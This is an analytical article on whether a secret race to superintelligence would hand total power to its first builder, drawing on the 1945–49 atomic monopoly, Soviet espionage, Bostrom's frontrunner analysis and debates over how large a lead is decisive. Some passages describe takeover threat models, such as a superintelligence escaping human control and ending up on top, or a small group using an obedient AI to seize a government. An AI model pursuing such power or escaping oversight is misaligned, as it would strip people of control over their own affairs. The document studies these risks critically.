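# Whether a secret race to superintelligence would give total power to whoever builds it first

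## The argument, step by step

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) far better than people at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built it yet, but a growing number of companies openly aim to, including Meta and Alibaba, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). The argument, in outline, is that the first builder could dominate everyone else. Rivals who saw that coming would try to stop the builder or steal the system, so the builder would work in secret, and whoever controlled the system would end up with total power.

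The same premises make some people afraid of a race and others eager to join it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think a race could be a disaster for everybody. Their paper, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), quotes President Donald Trump's version of the argument, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The full argument has five steps.

1. Superintelligence gives its holder a decisive strategic advantage over everyone without it.
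2. The first builder gets far enough ahead to use that advantage before others catch up.
3. Rivals foresee this and try to stop the system or steal it.
4. The builder foresees the rivals' reaction and works in secret.
5. Secrecy removes outside checks, so whoever controls the system holds total power.

Someone could accept the first two steps and reject the rest, or think the first two are false and still worry that governments will act as if they were true.

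### What each step claims

"Decisive strategic advantage" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses his definition: a level of technological and other advantages sufficient "to achieve complete world domination". The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, adds that dominating the world may take far more than being able to threaten its destruction, since the holder might also have to be safe from every present and future attack. The advantage required also changes over time, since a technology that could have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might be of little use for that today.

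A decisive strategic advantage is easy to confuse with a lesser kind of superiority. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal by an AI safety researcher, a former head of Google and the founder of a data company, separates "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". A state with subnuclear dominance could coerce its adversaries, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecks their infrastructure, but they would keep their nuclear deterrent. Under a strategic monopoly, the state would also have overturned the nuclear balance, and its rivals would have to accept its terms. Only the monopoly amounts to a decisive strategic advantage, so evidence that AI makes a military much stronger is far from enough to prove step 1.

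If a holder used the advantage fully, the result would be a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A holder could in principle have the advantage and decline to create a singleton.

Step 2 is about the lead, meaning how far one project is ahead of the next. One can measure a lead in time or in capability, and the two measures come apart when the pace of progress changes. Six months means little in a slow field. It could mean a great deal in an intelligence explosion, which is rapid progress that feeds itself because AI systems do the research that improves AI. On most accounts the explosion would start at about the level of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches skilled people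 at nearly all cognitive work. (Some writers, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum among them, set the bar for AGI at the most competent people rather than merely skilled ones.)

Supporters of what Amadori and colleagues call the "dominance doctrine" believe that from this point the gap between the leader and everyone else could only widen, so that even a small lead would become insurmountable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this. They imagine AI passing through numbered levels of capability. A project at level 30 may well be able to dominate one at level 15, but that doesn't mean it could dominate one at level 29. If they are right, the builder has to be first by a wide margin. Bostrom's reasoning about leads also depends on the size of the margin.

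The rivals in step 3 can try to catch up with the project or try to stop it. They can catch up by stealing the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, which let anyone with enough computers run it. They can also use distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, to gain part of its ability without access to the weights. To stop the project, they can sabotage it or launch a preventive attack, which a state makes now because it expects to be weaker later. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could itself keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which states sabotage any rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence.

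According to this argument, rivals have reason to act whatever the builder intends. If the builder keeps control of a superintelligence, its rivals are at its mercy. If the builder loses control, meaning that the AI system pursues its own goals and no person or state can stop it, the rivals are in danger along with the builder. To have this reason to act, rivals only need to believe that steps 1 and 2 might be true.

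Fear of rivals is only one motive for the secrecy in step 4. According to *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the leaders of an AGI project would also want secrecy because they feared a public backlash, competitors racing harder to catch up, and a shutdown by opponents at home. Several of these motives would apply even without foreign spies or saboteurs, so step 4 could happen even if step 3 did not.

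The outside checks in step 5 are legislators, courts, journalists, independent scientists and the public, who could ordinarily find out what a project is doing and object to it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race gives developers a reason to hide research ideas that competitors might copy, and that this secrecy conflicts with the openness on which public accountability depends. Removing these checks would not be enough to give a developer total power. The system would also have to be as strong as step 1 supposes and obey its developer.

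### Sam Harris and the 500,000 years

The best-known short version of the argument is in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (Harris, 2016), a TEDSummit talk by the neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris that has about 6.2 million views on TED's website. Most of the talk is about machines whose goals diverge from ours. But at one point Harris supposes that the machine does exactly what its makers intend, and asks what the Russians or the Chinese would do if they heard that a Silicon Valley company was about to deploy it. He says the machine could wage war with unprecedented power. "This is a winner-take-all scenario," he says, and to be six months ahead is "to be 500,000 years ahead, at a minimum". He adds that mere rumors of such a breakthrough could make our species "go berserk".

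That covers steps 1 to 3. In *Sam Harris TED Talk*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute, Davey (2016) writes that governments and companies in such a race could have strong incentives to attack whoever is about to succeed, which Harris leaves his audience to imagine. Harris does not discuss the builder's secrecy or how it would affect outside checks.

The arithmetic behind the figure is short. Electronic circuits, Harris says, work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a machine no cleverer than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT should think about a million times faster than they do. Then:

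- one week × 1,000,000 = 1,000,000 weeks, or about 19,200 years, which Harris rounds to 20,000;
- half a year × 1,000,000 = 500,000 years.

The multiplication is right, but the figure of a million compares the speed of components rather than the speed of thought. A computer may need an enormous number of operations to do what a researcher does in a moment. Hendrycks and colleagues start from the pace of actual AI systems, which they put at around 100 times that of a human. They then imagine 10,000 copies of one AI researcher working at that pace. Since 100 × 10,000 is 1,000,000, they arrive at the same number as Harris, but as an amount of labor rather than a speed. They do not conclude that progress would go a million times faster. Their cautious case is a tenfold speed-up overall, or a decade of AI development in one year.

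| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up | What a six-month lead is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Harris: circuits against biochemistry | 1,000,000 | 500,000 years of thinking |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: pace of one AI researcher | 100 | 50 years of thinking |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: cautious case for AI development as a whole | 10 | 5 years of progress |

So the same six-month lead can amount to 500,000 years or five, depending on what one counts. Even a five-year lead would give a country a large advantage, like having the AI of December 2026 while its rival has the AI of December 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It is much less clear whether the country could rule its rival, and the 500,000-year figure wrongly makes that question look settled.

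Power also takes more than thinking time. Rendall and colleagues report the objection that even the most brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. A machine could do a thousand years' worth of thinking about missile defense, and its owner would still not have a single new interceptor. Harris has a partial reply, since the talk also imagines a machine that designs the machines that do the physical work. But the first of those machines would have to be built in ordinary factories at roughly ordinary speed.

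Counting the half-million years of thinking as a lead also assumes that the results stay with the builder. A rival who stole a copy of the weights in the fifth month would get most of the benefit of that thinking without having to repeat it.

### Where the steps pull against each other

Step 3 assumes that rivals are alarmed enough to steal, sabotage or attack. That is hard to reconcile with step 5, which assumes that they have failed and that the holder has nothing more to fear from them.

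If rivals steal the system, two parties hold it and nobody has a monopoly. If they succeed in sabotaging it, nobody holds it for the time being. Hendrycks and colleagues hope for this second outcome, a stalemate that postpones superintelligence. If both theft and sabotage fail, the rivals have no covert options left at the moment when they have most to fear, and the case for open war is stronger than before.

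A little notation makes the dependence plain. Let *s* be the chance that theft or sabotage succeeds, and *w* the chance that rivals who have failed at both go to war and wreck the project that way. The builder's chance of a monopoly, given that it would otherwise have got one, is

(1 − *s*) × (1 − *w*).

If each were one half, the builder would be left with one chance in four. The halves are only an illustration, because nobody knows the real values. But the harder the rivals try in step 3, the higher *s* goes, and their failure tends to raise *w*. So anyone who finds step 3 more convincing should think a lasting monopoly less likely.

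How high *w* might be is disputed. Rendall and colleagues note that states have fought preventive wars when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but they give reasons to doubt that this would happen here. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's program. The leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either risking nuclear war over research that looks harmless. However, they also point out that the United States accepted such a risk in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think war would become especially likely if it were evident that the other side's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion.

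That last condition is why the builder would want secrecy. Rivals who see no explosion have no reason to attack, so if secrecy works, both *s* and *w* fall and the monopoly becomes possible again. Partial secrecy may be worse than none, because rivals then know that something is happening but have to guess how far it has gone. The full argument therefore holds only in a fairly narrow case, where rivals suspect enough to drive the builder into hiding but then learn too little to act.

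A weaker version of the claim is easier to believe. A project could stay secret from its own country's legislature and public even if a foreign intelligence service discovered it. The AI Futures Project expects this outcome for an American project, with the Chinese Communist Party finding out regardless of what the American public knew. There would then be no outside checks at home, and the people in charge might hold overwhelming power over their own country while facing an equal abroad. That would be bad even though it falls short of world domination.

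### Who would hold the power

"Whoever controls the system" could mean a state, a company, a few people inside either, or the AI itself, and the steps of the argument support some of these better than others.

Writers on strategy mostly assume the builder is a state. A state has an army to use the advantage and territory where it can protect the computers, and steps 1 and 3 fit it most naturally. In Harris's version the builder is a company, which is closer to how AI development actually works. But a company has no army of its own for step 3, so if it frightens foreign governments it needs its own government to defend it, and that government will want something in return.

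In steps 4 and 5, power would go to a smaller group. According to the AI Futures Project, the company's leaders and select members of the executive branch would make the decisions in a secret project, and they could instruct the system to help them take over first the American government and later the world. It would then be misleading to say that "the United States" or "the company" had won, since most citizens and employees would have no more say than foreigners. Discussing the dominance doctrine, Amadori and colleagues raise a related doubt about whether a state that won the race could remain internally stable.

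If humans lose control of the superintelligence, the last candidate for total power is the AI itself. Rendall and colleagues observe that a state with a decisive advantage could turn international relations from anarchy into hierarchy, and that a superintelligence that escaped human control might stand at the top. Amadori and colleagues call this view the "extinction doctrine". It largely shares the dominance doctrine's expectations about the pace and extent of AI development but denies that the winner would stay in charge. People who hold what they call the "replacement doctrine" reject the argument at step 1, because they expect AI to take over much human work without letting any one actor prevail over all the others.

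The American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is a historical test of steps 1 to 3. Bostrom's account of the frontrunner tests step 2, and the problem of a nuclear-armed rival tests step 1. The founding of OpenAI bears on step 5, where the feared holder of power is a company. The scenario *AI 2027* and the habits of AI companies bear on step 4. The copying and theft of American models and the threat of sabotage test step 3. A government superintelligence project tests step 5 at home. Proposals to halt or slow the race test whether states could agree to stop before step 3 begins.

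## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It had built them in secret, Soviet spies had stolen the design, and some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had its own. No other episode in history matches the first four steps of the argument as closely, yet the United States did not come to rule the world.

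### A secret with half a million employees

The Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the bomb, employed 125,310 people at its peak, according to *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). Less than two years earlier, the bomb had been little more than an idea on paper. Turnover was high, so about half a million people, or one American in 250, worked on the project during the war. It cost about $2 billion, less than 1 percent of American spending on the war.

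Most of the Manhattan Project's money went to producing the explosive material. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, accounted for 63 percent of spending up to the end of 1945, and the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, for another 21 percent. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, accounted for only 4 percent. A country whose spies stole the design would therefore still have to build the factories.

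*WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (FAS, 2014), a note from the Federation of American Scientists, describes how officials kept the project secret. They divided the work so that people learned only what their own jobs required. They also disguised the sites, hid the budget and told Congress as little as possible. Security officers still investigated more than 1,500 leaks, most of which seem to have been careless talk. In 1943 several ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. As Bayesian Investor's *The Manhattan Project* (2022) points out, hiring a hundred thousand workers was bound to cause some comment in local newspapers, and telling editors too much about what to leave out would have drawn attention to the project.

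General Leslie Groves, the project's director, worried about Congress as well as foreign spies. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on what the period might teach AI policymakers, reports that he feared Congress would cut off the money or subject the project's leaders to investigations after the war. It argues that avoiding oversight at home took priority over preventing espionage. The secrecy worked against Germany, Japan, the American public and, largely, Congress, but it failed against the Soviet Union. As a result, a foreign rival knew more about a decisive weapon than most members of Congress did.

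### What the spies passed on

The Soviet Union heard about work on an atomic bomb before the Manhattan Project formally existed. *Espionage and the Manhattan Project (1940-1945)* (OSTI), a US Department of Energy history, dates the first report to September 1941 and says it probably came from John Cairncross, a British official's private secretary. The secrecy itself provided a second clue. Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that British and American scientists were suddenly publishing far less about fission, and warned Stalin in a letter in April 1942. An AI company that abruptly stopped publishing might alert its rivals in the same way.

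The most valuable spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team and passed on detailed information about the design of the bomb. Theodore Hall, an American physicist who was 19 when he volunteered, gave a less detailed account that confirmed much of what Fuchs had said. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, sent information through his wife and his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. None of the three knew that the other two were spying. Allan Nunn May handed over what he had learned at the project's Canadian branch, along with a tiny sample of uranium-235, and Russell McNutt supplied plant designs for Oak Ridge. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* puts the total at about 10,000 pages of technical material, passed on by fewer than 0.1 percent of the project's employees.

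Security forces caught none of the spies at Los Alamos (Wellerstein, *Why spy?*, 2015). Yet the Manhattan Project's internal history, written in 1944, expressed confidence that prompt action had kept any substantial amount of information from getting out. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes the passage, which stayed classified for 70 years. Evidently, a government can lose its most important secret without knowing it.

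Hall's motive fits step 3 of the argument closely. According to notes from the KGB's archives, he wanted to keep the Soviet Union from being blackmailed at a future peace conference. So fear of a monopoly led someone inside the project to help break it, without the rival having to threaten or bribe him.

Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved. OSTI says at least 12 to 18 months. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, estimates that the Soviet Union could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, which implies that the spies saved two to three years. Another historian, Michael Gordin, questions whether they saved any time, since Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything they received, but he accepts that the intelligence spared them a great deal of uncertainty. Holloway's view seems more plausible, because checking a design is usually easier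 than inventing one. The Americans also helped by publishing the Smyth Report, an official account of the project, within a week of Hiroshima. Soviet engineers used it as a checklist of problems to solve.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949. It was nearly identical to the device the Americans had tested four years earlier.

### Why the monopoly did not become world rule

The United States had very few bombs for most of this period. The official figures come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*, from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, gives higher figures.

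| Year | Department of Energy | NRDC |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) cites an estimate that defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400 bombs. By either count of the stockpile, the United States did not have that many until 1951, two years after its monopoly ended. The military also lacked trained teams to assemble the few bombs it had. Someone present when President Harry Truman learned the true state of the stockpile in 1947 recalled that he "looked grim and gray".

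Delivering the bombs was also difficult. During the war the Army Air Forces had modified only 46 B-29 bombers to carry atomic bombs, and the bombers needed bases within range of their targets. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes the first American plan for a war with the Soviet Union, which relied on bases in Britain, Egypt and India. Truman sent B-29s to Europe during the Berlin crisis of July 1948 to signal resolve, but those aircraft could not carry atomic bombs.

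Even a successful air offensive would probably not have won the war. In May 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry. The committee thought the attack might also unify the population and make people more willing to fight. As Holloway explains in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, the war plan of December 1949 assumed that bombing would not stop Soviet armies from overrunning Western Europe. The Western allies would have to hold Britain and North Africa and then fight their way back onto the continent, much as they had in 1944. The fragmentary Soviet evidence suggests that planners in Moscow expected a similar war.

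The United States did not have a decisive strategic advantage, even with a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in existence. Its own military did not think the monopoly was enough to defeat its main rival quickly, let alone everyone else.

The bomb was not much use for intimidation either. Stalin expected the Americans to use it to extract concessions, and he responded with a policy he called "tenacity and steadfastness". At a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, the Americans hoped the Soviets would give way more easily, but found them more stubborn. Holloway concludes that the bomb made Soviet leaders more cautious about war but also less willing to compromise, because they feared looking weak.

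Truman's reluctance to use the bomb also mattered. In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, a study of Truman and the bomb, Wellerstein argues that the president associated it with the slaughter of civilians and believed that nobody should ever use it again. Even so, in September 1948 Truman endorsed a policy paper that required the United States to be ready to use atomic weapons. It is hard to say how much his restraint changed the outcome. It could have made little difference in 1946, when the United States had nine bombs, but it could have made more by 1949, when the arsenal was much larger.

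### Preventive war, an ultimatum and the Baruch Plan

Some Americans thought the country should attack while it was still ahead. They reasoned, according to Time's *Background For War* (1950), that American superiority in atomic weapons would never be greater than it was then and would almost certainly shrink.

Several advocates of preventive war held senior positions. In December 1947 the board evaluating the Bikini atomic tests recommended that the United States redefine aggression so that it could strike before an enemy inflicted serious damage. The Joint Chiefs agreed that the president should consider this. Admiral Ralph Ofstie, an adviser to the board, argued for preventive war in a classified memo in April 1948. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the country should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation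 for peace". General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview soon afterward, and the head of the Air Force removed him from his post. Truman, who wrote in his memoirs that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace", rejected the idea.

Gentile shows that the idea of preventive war influenced American planning without ever becoming official policy. But in step 3 of the argument, the rivals who are behind attack the leader, whereas in the 1940s the people who wanted to attack were in the leading country and were afraid of losing their lead. The Soviet Union, which was behind, resorted to theft and a crash program of its own. The monopoly is therefore good evidence that a rival will steal, but it gives no example of a weaker rival starting a war.

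The British philosopher Bertrand Russell preferred an ultimatum. In October 1945 he proposed a confederation of nations, led by the United States, that would press the Soviet Union to join. He said that if the Soviet Union had time to consider and still refused, war would be justified, and "a casus belli would not be difficult to find". Many people have read this as a call for preventive war. Blitz replies in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* that Russell was proposing a conditional threat meant to prevent war. That fairly describes Russell's intention, but such a threat works only if the other side gives in, and Stalin's behavior in London suggests that he might not have.

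The Baruch Plan was an American proposal to end the monopoly by agreement. The financier Bernard Baruch presented it to the United Nations in June 1946. It would have put the world's atomic resources, including the American arsenal, under an international authority with powers of inspection. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of violators. Soviet negotiators objected to the inspections and to the loss of the veto, and the talks deadlocked.

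The timing made agreement harder. Stalin had ordered a crash program on August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, and in 1946 his government set a target of about the start of 1948 for the first test. Accepting the plan would have meant giving up a bomb he expected to have in less than two years and trusting an institution in which the United States had more friends. American trust was also falling. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites research suggesting that the exposure of May's spying in 1946 reduced the chance of international control. If so, the spying that helped the Soviet Union catch up also made an agreement to stop the race harder to reach.

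### How far the analogy with AI holds

The nuclear case is probably most misleading as a guide to how fast AI would improve. The American stockpile grew 85-fold between 1945 and 1949, but the bombs changed much less. Their average explosive power, calculated from official totals, rose from 20 kilotons to about 25. In Hendrycks and colleagues' cautious case, AI progress speeds up tenfold, so a four-year lead would equal 40 years of progress at the earlier pace.

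A bomb also cannot help design the next bomb. The United States tested its first atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union did, and its first full hydrogen bomb, in November 1952, three years before, so its lead did not grow. An AI system might help design its successor, which could lengthen the leading project's lead. This is the strongest reason to think the 1940s are a poor guide to a race for superintelligence.

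AI would be easier to copy than the bomb was, which points in the opposite direction. Even with the stolen design, the Soviet Union needed about 600,000 people to make its bomb, according to estimates Wellerstein has seen. Someone who stole a model's weights would need only enough computers to run them. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spying will matter less if progress comes mainly from making models larger, since the obstacle would then be hardware rather than ideas. But that reasoning applies to stolen ideas, whereas a thief who takes the weights also gets the result of the expensive training.

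The thief would still need chips, as the Soviet Union needed uranium. The Western allies tried to corner the world's supply of high-quality uranium ore, but the poorer ore left to the Soviet Union was good enough for making plutonium, and the spies had supplied a design for a plutonium bomb. Stolen methods for getting more out of fewer or weaker chips could similarly undermine an attempt to restrict the chip supply.

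Both countries' programs were hard to follow despite their large facilities. Oak Ridge and Hanford were huge industrial sites, yet German and Japanese intelligence never got beyond rumors, and the CIA expected the Soviet bomb several years later than it came. Satellites would now make a site of that size much harder to hide, and a large data center is easy enough to find. But from above, a data center used to train a superintelligence may look just like one used to answer customers' questions, so a rival could know where the project was and still have little idea how advanced it was.

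Ownership also differs. The American government paid for and controlled the bomb, whereas private companies do most of the leading AI research. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* predicts that this will change who spies and why. The atomic spies mostly acted from ideology, and some risked execution. People who spy on a company face lower penalties, companies have no equivalent of the government's security clearance system, and money is likely to be a stronger motive. Some people have called for a Manhattan Project for AI, which would remove part of this difference.

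### Whether a less restrained holder could have used it

An obvious reply is that the United States failed to dominate the world because it did not try. A commenter called JoshuaFox makes this case under *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He suggests that the Americans could have dominated the world if they had attacked Soviet cities with their first few bombs and quickly built more while the Soviet Union was off balance.

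Another commenter, Lumifer, answers that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, its army and most of its manufacturing to the Germans in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Lumifer adds that Stalin might have responded by taking the rest of Europe. The American figures support Lumifer, at least for the early years. The United States had nine bombs in 1946, and the Joint Chiefs' committee later doubted that even an attack on 70 cities would defeat the Soviet Union. After a conquest, the United States would still have had to stop every other country from building a bomb, including its ally Britain, which tested one in 1952.

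A third commenter, Larks, argues that the United States would probably have refused a gamble with a 50 percent chance of world power and a 50 percent chance of destruction, but that an AI with no aversion to risk might accept it. This is a good reason not to rely on restraint, but it does not make the gamble more likely to succeed. Grace adds that even if the country could have dominated the world, a small group within it would have found it hard to do so. Dominating the world with the bomb would have required factories, aircrews and an army to occupy the ground, and all of those people would have had to cooperate. A small group with an obedient superintelligence might not need many of them.

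The reply is more convincing for the years just after 1949. Holloway estimates that without its spies, the Soviet Union would have needed until 1951 or 1952 to build a bomb. If he is right, the monopoly would have lasted until the United States had between 438 and 841 bombs by the official count, more than the 400 that planners thought necessary. It is uncertain whether that would have been enough, and Truman would still have had to be willing to use them. But Fuchs and Hall may have helped end the monopoly shortly before the American arsenal was large enough to exploit it.

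## Bostrom's frontrunner and the lead it would need

The United States had the atomic bomb four years before any other country, but that lead did not give it power over the world. In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asks how long a lead an AI project would need. The answer depends on the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If the takeoff is much shorter than the lead, the first project completes it before the second begins. If the takeoff lasts for decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and none may ever get far enough ahead.

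According to Katja Grace, who summarized the chapter for the online reading group, Bostrom found that the leaders in past technological races were usually a few months to a few years ahead. If takeoff lasted only a few days, one project would therefore almost certainly finish before any other started. The outcome is harder to predict if takeoff lasts a year or several years and the second project starts before the first has finished.

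Even then, the second project could end up far behind without its delay growing. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) describes a toy model that the early AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AI takes over the work of making computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the AI researchers, so the next doubling takes half as long. The first takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. Suppose a rival follows the same path six months later.

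| Years since the leader started | Leader's speed | Rival's speed | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 times |
| 3 | 4 | 2.7 | 1.5 times |
| 3.5 | 8 | 4 | 2 times |
| 3.75 | 16 | 5.3 | 3 times |
| 3.94 | 64 | 7.1 | 9 times |

The rival is six months behind in every row. Taken literally, the model reaches infinite speed after four years, which hardly anyone expects, but the advantage grows well before then.

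Bostrom also considers other things that could widen or narrow the gap, such as ideas spreading from one project to another, or a government regulating the leader or confiscating its winnings. Grace adds that early in a takeoff, most of the improvement still comes from people outside the project, so the rest of the world should be improving about as fast. The leader can pull away on its own only after what Bostrom calls the crossover, when most of a system's improvement comes from its own work.

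### What a six-month lead is worth

The arithmetic is simpler if progress is steady. If capability doubles every *T* months, a lead of *L* months is worth a factor of

2^(*L*/*T*).

If capability doubles once a year, a project with a six-month lead is 2^(6/12), or about 1.4, times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes the project 2^6, or 64, times as capable. This is like a laboratory competing against one with 10 researchers when it has 14 in the first case and 640 in the second.

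The formula only works for a quantity that can sensibly be doubled, and intelligence may not be one. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, the usual rating system. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of winning, and neither scale is the true one. It is safer to apply the formula to the amount of research a project can do with a given set of computers. Even then, a project with 64 times as much research labor would not have 64 times as much military power, and it might not even make discoveries 64 times as fast.

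The formula also assumes that the rival gets no help from the leader. A rival that copies the leader's work can move faster than the leader did, because it can skip the attempts that failed.

### The size of the winning project

Bostrom thought a successful AI project might be quite small. If most of the necessary ideas were already public, a small team could add the last few and put them together. A handful of people could also control even a project with a huge staff.

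Governments that foresaw an intelligence explosion would want to monitor the leading projects or take them over. Bostrom expected them to find large projects easily, but a small one designed to be secret from the outset could be hard to trace. Governments might also fail to understand what they were seeing, especially if companies and academics resisted any suggestion that their research was dangerous. Larks, a commenter in Grace's reading group, argues that a government will be tempted to race rather than to stop the race. The most successful projects have a lot of money and employ well-known experts, so nationalizing them is easier than banning every project in every basement.

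The leading AI projects of 2026 are large. *The finances of AI*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A government could hardly overlook a company spending this much, although it could still misjudge what the company's newest models can do. A government takeover is therefore now more plausible than a small secret project taking the lead unnoticed.

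### Could one project outproduce the world?

In a guest contribution to Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objects that new technologies usually spread and hardly ever give a small group a decisive advantage. A small group with better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless the technology is good enough to make up for the difference in size. The group also has a strong reason to sell or lease the technology, because it is worth more when more people use it. In wartime the group might refuse to sell to the enemy, but it would still share with allies, and the world would end up with a few large factions.

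Christiano estimates that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. That would make its work worth $10 trillion a year, about an eighth of the world's output in 2014.

Anthropic now spends close to $40 billion a year on computing alone. It would need a 250-fold increase to reach the same $10 trillion. Because the world economy has grown by about half since 2014, reaching the same share of it would take closer to a 400-fold increase, and matching all of it would take about a 3,000-fold increase. The gap is still enormous, but the leading laboratories have closed a good part of it by raising more money.

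The formula converts each requirement into a lead. A 10,000-fold advantage is a little over 13 doublings, and a 250-fold advantage is about eight.

| Capability doubles every | A six-month lead is worth | Lead needed for 250-fold | Lead needed for 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 8 years | 13 years |
| 6 months | 2 times | 4 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 months | 4 times | 2 years | 3.3 years |
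| 1 month | 64 times | 8 months | 13 months |

A lead of eight months, which is common, would be enough if capability doubled every month, but no plausible lead would be enough if it doubled once a year. A budget 40 times larger reduces the number of doublings needed by only about five, so the speed of progress matters much more than the size of the laboratory.

A commenter called diegocaleiro thinks an AI project could take power with less than the half of world output that Christiano requires. It might only need to overcome the armies of the northern hemisphere, or it could steal wealth faster than others created it. Christiano replies that even a 1,000-fold increase would leave the billion-dollar team smaller than the world's militaries, and that a rich company is more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to get away with robbing everyone else. The first part of this reply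 is out of date. If the world's militaries spend about $3 trillion a year, a laboratory spending $40 billion would need only a 75-fold increase to match them. The second part is still persuasive because companies, unlike governments, don't have armies.

Christiano does accept one route to a decisive advantage, an abrupt change in the relative value of different resources. If AI research suddenly became far more valuable than everything else, a company's share of the world's resources could jump from 0.01 percent to 90 percent. He thinks this unlikely, particularly if people see it coming, but agrees with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive advantage, so they disagree mainly about how fast the changes would be.

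### A runaway leader in a slow takeoff

AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a leading project could pull far ahead of its rivals even if Christiano is right about the speed. He adopts Christiano's picture of the future, in which change resembles the Industrial Revolution but is 10 to 100 times faster. He estimates at least a 30 percent chance that one project could then take over the world if it chose to.

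Kokotajlo claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, Germany in 1939 would probably have beaten the combined armies of 1910, and iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. By this argument, if a 30-year lead was enough then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough when everything happens 10 to 100 times faster.

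No country ever got 30 years ahead, so Kokotajlo has to explain how an AI project could gain an equivalent lead. In his model, each project decides whether to publish each innovation it makes or keep it secret. A project can use everything anyone has published, plus its own secret innovations.

For example, suppose nine projects each make 10 innovations a year and publish half of them, while a tenth makes 12.

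- If the tenth project also publishes half, the public pool grows by 51 a year. The leader can use 57 innovations and each rival 56.
- If it publishes nothing, the pool grows by only 45. The leader can still use 57, but each rival is down to 50.

The leader increases its margin from one innovation to seven by keeping its work secret, without doing any extra research. The rest of the world still produces far more innovations, 90 to the leader's 12. If innovations also help a project innovate faster, the leader's margin grows more quickly.

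The main weakness of the argument is that the nine rivals in this example could share everything with one another. They would then have 90 innovations between them, and the leader would fall far behind. Kokotajlo answers that AI researchers would find it hard to form such a coalition, because progress depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition would amount to another project, which could gain a decisive advantage. But if a coalition of latecomers can win, being first does not determine who gains that advantage.

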